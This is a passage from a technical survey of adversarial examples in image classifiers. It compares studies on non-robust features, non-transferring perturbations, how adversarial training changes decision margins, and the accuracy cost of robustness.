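Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other perturbations fool a network without containing such information. He trained one ResNet-18 to attack and ten more from different random starting weights. He then searched for perturbations that minimise

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where f is the attacked network, the fᵢ are the other ten, and L is the cross-entropy loss. The first term makes the attacked network choose the target class t, and the second keeps the others on the correct class y. These perturbations fooled the attacked network at least 98.6% of the time, but they rarely fooled a new one.

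Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of perturbation. In one setting he changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, and in the other he limited the perturbation's Euclidean length to 2.5, five times Ilyas and colleagues' limit. The last two columns show how often a network trained on the relabelled images assigned clean test images to the correct class and to the next class.

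| Limit | Perturbation | Fools a new network | Correct class | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per pixel value | Standard | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| 8/255 per pixel value | Non-transferring | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Length 2.5 | Standard | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Length 2.5 | Non-transferring | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With the non-transferring perturbations, the new network learned the visible content and got nearly every clean image wrong. Even standard perturbations didn't always outweigh that content. Under the per-pixel limit, the new network chose the next class more often than the correct one. How much a network relies on non-robust features in this experiment therefore depends on how the perturbations are limited.

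Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial perturbations exploit useful features, and that fixing accidental flaws in networks therefore won't eliminate adversarial perturbations. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's results fit the trend they had found, since perturbations that don't transfer to other networks also don't teach a new network anything useful. The two experiments are compatible, and the remaining question is how common each kind of perturbation is.

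Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile informative direction. Its images are all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel value and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier that averages the pixels can withstand changes of 0.9 to every value. But once a ResNet-18 had fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training images, changes of 0.01 altered its decision on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one epoch, before it had fitted the wrong labels. The fragility, which is the same kind as in benign overfitting, appeared only when the dataset had both pixel noise and wrong labels.

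He also objects to Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features. For any robust feature, one can construct a fragile function that agrees with it on all the data and differs only elsewhere. Every dataset therefore has useful non-robust features under the definition, so we learn little about a dataset by showing that it has them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition is looser than the intuition behind it, but argue that a classifier couldn't learn to classify clean images from such artificial features. The relabelling experiment is therefore better evidence about the data than the definition.

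### Measuring how common each kind is

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues replicated both experiments on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). Networks trained on standard perturbations reached 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with next-class targets. With non-transferring perturbations, accuracy was 11.3% and 7.8%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

They then measured how much a perturbation changes the output of four other networks, identical to the attacked one except for their random starting weights. They divided this change by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the other networks also treat the perturbed image as a different class. A value near 0 means the perturbation exploits something specific to the attacked network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

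The table shows the percentage of successful perturbations with a value below 0.1 for three ResNet-50s. One was trained normally, one with adversarial training, and one with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights where small changes to the weights themselves don't raise the loss much.

| Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
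| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

For the ordinary network, most of the smallest successful perturbations were bugs, while larger ones nearly always exploited features that the other networks shared. Far fewer perturbations succeeded against the adversarially trained network, so its column doesn't mean that it had more bugs. At 5/255 it still classified 78.8% of perturbed images correctly, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network.

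SAM made bugs rarer without making the features more robust. Changing the features that an ordinary network shares with its copies took a perturbation with an average Euclidean length of 0.38. SAM left that average unchanged, while adversarial training raised it to 1.61. The two methods therefore protect against different weaknesses, although both can improve accuracy on slightly perturbed images.

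Non-transferring perturbations (bugs) are also easier to disrupt than standard ones. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to perturbed images. Images with standard perturbations were still classified as the target class 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for images with non-transferring perturbations, 85.7% of which returned to their original class. However, training included these transformations, so the ordinary features had to survive them.

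The measure treats agreement between networks as a sign that a pattern comes from the data, but all five networks have the same architecture, so they could agree because of its biases instead. Convolutional networks have such biases even before training, as the neural anisotropy directions show. Perturbations that exploit random starting weights should still count as bugs, because those weights differ between networks. The measure would be more convincing if the comparison group included several architectures.

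### Whether non-robust features are real features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a second kind of dataset from Ilyas and colleagues' paper. Each example is made by changing one image until a trained network's last hidden layer responds to it as it does to a second image, and is then given the second image's label. The dataset is called "robust" if the network was adversarially trained and "non-robust" if it was trained in the ordinary way.

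Ilyas and colleagues had found that ordinary training on either dataset produced a network with about 85% to 88% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Only the robust dataset gave any resistance to perturbations of length 0.5. Accuracy under these perturbations was 21.9% after ordinary training on the robust dataset, 0% after ordinary training on the original images, and 70.9% after adversarial training.

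Li and colleagues tested whether the same features are useful to networks that learn without labels, using three training methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar descriptions to altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing parts, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal description and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from ordinary images. With contrastive learning on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 0.79 for the robust dataset and 0.43 for the non-robust one. The lowest ratios across all the methods were 0.79 for the robust dataset and 0.31 for the non-robust one.

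Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to supervised learning and not truly useful. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Training without labels does little to make a network pick out a faint pattern that helps distinguish classes, and training it to ignore small alterations to an image may even teach it to discard the pattern. The pattern can still carry label information that a supervised network uses on new images. The two groups disagree partly because Ilyas and colleagues use "useful" to mean correlated with the label, while Li and colleagues use it to mean helpful to several ways of learning. Li and colleagues also didn't test the relabelled images, so their results don't refute Ilyas and colleagues' main evidence.

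Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on the robust dataset resist stronger attacks poorly. Crawford and colleagues found the same. At a perturbation size of 8/255, their adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 61.6%, compared with 2.0% for a network trained on a robust dataset. Only 9.6% of the successful perturbations at that size were bugs by their measure. The network trained on the robust dataset was therefore using non-robust features, which the dataset was meant to exclude.

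One reason may be that the two kinds of feature can't be fully separated. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) gives evidence that non-robust features respond to small patterns that usually occur as part of larger patterns a person can recognise. If so, an image that contains the larger pattern also contains the small one, and a network trained in the ordinary way can learn to respond to either.

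### Keeping the correct labels

Nakkiran notes that the relabelling experiment implies a way to sabotage training without changing any labels. A network trained on images perturbed towards the next class, and labelled as that class, tends to classify clean images correctly. Shifting every training label back one class restores the original labels but also shifts the network's predictions back one class. An attacker who imperceptibly perturbed every training image could therefore make the network assign 43.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images to the class before the correct one.

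Adversarial training also perturbs the images and keeps their correct labels, but it has the opposite effect because the perturbations keep changing. Each step searches for a small change to each image that raises the current network's loss, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. If the network begins to rely on a fragile pattern, the next perturbations reverse that pattern, so it no longer reliably predicts the label.

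Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, analyse this for logistic regression when each coordinate can change by up to c. The worst change moves every coordinate by c in the direction that lowers the score, which lowers it by c times the sum of the absolute weights. For an input x with label y, the loss becomes

log(1 + exp(−y w·x + c‖w‖₁)), where ‖w‖₁ = Σⱼ|wⱼ|.

One example has two positive training points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), and c = 1/4. In ordinary training, the first point determines the max-margin solution because it is closer to the origin. The solution points along (2, 1), so both coordinates contribute to the score.

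Under adversarial training, if both weights are positive, the worst change moves the first point to (1/4, 0) and the second to (1/4, 1/4). The first point limits the margin, and its second coordinate is now zero, so weight on that coordinate doesn't raise its score. The best direction is therefore (1, 0). With weights of length 1, the lowest score after the worst change is 0.25 along (1, 0) and 0.22 along (2, 1). Without any change, (2, 1) does better, with a lowest score of 0.56 compared with 0.50.

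The adversarially trained classifier thus becomes exactly invariant to the second coordinate. That coordinate is positive in both training points and stays positive in the second under any permitted perturbation, but because it can be reduced to zero in the first, it drops out of the solution.

Feng and Paudice prove that gradient descent with any constant step size converges to this kind of robust max-margin direction if the training set remains linearly separable after every permitted change. After t steps, the distance from the limiting direction shrinks like (ln ln t)/(ln t), slightly slower than in ordinary training. The two-point example shows why. Both points increase the first weight, so it grows like ln t. Only the second point increases the second weight, and that point's contribution to the gradient shrinks as its score rises, so the second weight grows like ln ln t.

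With a small step size η, the second weight is still about 18% of the first when ηt reaches 16 million, so in practice the classifier would only become less sensitive to the second coordinate.

Adversarial training can also reduce the loss much more slowly. For any c and any number of steps, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the loss stays above a fixed level for all of those steps. On such data the loss also rises infinitely often, whereas in ordinary logistic regression it eventually falls at every step, even with large step sizes.

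### Low-frequency perturbations and high-frequency margins

If the Euclidean length of the change is limited to c, the worst change lowers every score by c‖w‖. This amount is the same for all weight vectors of a given length, so the max-margin direction of a linear classifier doesn't change. The effect in the two-point example therefore comes from limiting each coordinate separately.

In *Hold me tight!*, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the margins of deep networks along different image frequencies after Euclidean adversarial training. Margins were much larger than after ordinary training, and on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet they grew most at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, where margins had been fairly even across frequencies after ordinary training, the network became far less sensitive to high frequencies than to low ones.

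The perturbations used during training on CIFAR-10 were mostly low-frequency, with hardly any high-frequency content. So moving the training images along one set of directions changed the boundary mainly along others. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compare this with their synthetic dataset, where a small shift along the linear feature made a network stop using the alternating one. They suggest that adversarial training works through the same sensitivity, keeping the network from using some informative features.

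A simpler possible explanation is that perturbations contain little high-frequency content because the network has already stopped using high frequencies. An efficient perturbation lies along the directions to which the network is sensitive. In a linear classifier, the perturbation's squared length along each coordinate is proportional to the squared weight, so a coordinate with three times the margin of another gets a ninth as much.

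Ilyas and colleagues' Gaussian model shows how this could happen. They prove that, up to some limit on the perturbation, adversarial training under a Euclidean constraint leaves the estimated class means unchanged but replaces each variance s with

s/2 + a + √(as + s²/4),

where a is zero in ordinary training and positive in adversarial training. (The proof uses a slightly relaxed version of the training problem.) This makes little difference to a large variance but can multiply a small one many times, and the classifier's weights fall accordingly. The table applies the formula to the earlier two-coordinate example, with values of a chosen for illustration. The margins are those of an input at its class mean.

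| a | Accuracy | Overall margin | Margin along coordinate 1 | Margin along coordinate 2 | Share of perturbation along coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 0.25 | 5.0 | 0.25 | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 90.8% | 0.67 | 1.3 | 0.77 | 75% |
| 1 | 86.3% | 0.99 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 18% |

In the last row, most of the perturbation lies along the first coordinate, but the margin has grown only along the second. Photographs vary much more at low frequencies than at high ones, so low frequencies resemble the first coordinate and high frequencies the second. The match is only partial, because in the model the margin along the first coordinate falls, while the deep networks' measured margins rose overall.

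Limiting the training perturbations to low frequencies would help decide between the two explanations. If high-frequency margins still grew, low-frequency perturbations would be enough to cause the change. In the Gaussian model, perturbing only the first coordinate should instead make the classifier rely more on the second.

### The cost in accuracy

The table compares Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' networks after ordinary and adversarial training. The last column gives accuracy on adversarially perturbed test images.

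| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 99.35% | 98.32% | 76.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 89.39% | 73.76% | 50.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 82.20% | 52.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 82.90% | 54.86% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 57.90% | 35.16% |

DenseNet-121 lost ten percentage points of accuracy on clean images and still misclassified almost half the perturbed ones. These networks date from 2020, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues didn't tune their training, so adversarial training can achieve better results than these.

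The Gaussian model predicts a loss of accuracy because the classifier comes to rely less on the second coordinate, which is the better predictor. But the trade-off isn't inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe similar data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, although ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile one.

Architecture also affects the result. Swapping low and high frequencies doesn't change how large the margins can be, but it made a robust boundary harder for DenseNet-121 to find because the informative patterns no longer suited its architecture as well. The network's accuracy on perturbed CIFAR-10 images was 54.86% after adversarial training on the normal dataset and 42.32% after adversarial training on the swapped version.

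### Perturbing only 100 images

Adversarial training perturbs the whole training set, but perturbing only a few images can move the decision boundary near them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a ResNet-18 with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and chose 100 training images at random. They used DeepFool to move each image just across the boundary, then replaced the original with the perturbed version, keeping the correct label. They then trained the network a little further.

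Test accuracy stayed at 90%. The distance to the boundary in the direction of the original perturbation increased greatly around the 100 images, but changed much less around 1,000 unaltered images.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compare this with support vector machines, where a few examples determine the boundary. But the change here was mostly local, whereas moving a support vector in a linear classifier moves the boundary for every input. This is probably because the perturbed images contain patterns the network associates with another class, so they act like mislabelled examples. The network can fit 100 such exceptions among 50,000 images by adjusting the boundary around each one. When every image is perturbed anew at each training step, local adjustments are much harder to find, and it becomes easier to lower the loss by using different features.

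### Excessive invariance

A classifier can also be too stable. In the two-point example, suppose that the ordinary solution, (2, 1), is the true rule. Starting from (1/2, 1/2), lowering the second coordinate below −1 changes the true class. The adversarially trained classifier's limit, (1, 0), assigns the same class however far that coordinate falls. Its directional margin is infinite, which would count as perfect robustness, but it misclassifies every point on this path whose second coordinate is below −1.

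Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues cite *Fundamental tradeoffs between invariance and sensitivity to adversarial perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and others, 2020), which argues that excessive invariance can explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy. Adversarial training gives every image within the permitted perturbation limit the label of the original image. If the limit is large enough that the true class changes within it, the network is trained to ignore the difference that separates the classes.

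The usual robustness test can't detect this excessive invariance, because it counts any change of decision within the permitted distance as an error, so a network that wrongly keeps its decision is scored as correct. Detecting it requires inputs whose true class has changed while the network's decision hasn't, and for photographs a person usually has to judge whether the class has changed. A large margin along an informative direction is therefore ambiguous until someone checks how far an input can move in that direction before its true class changes.
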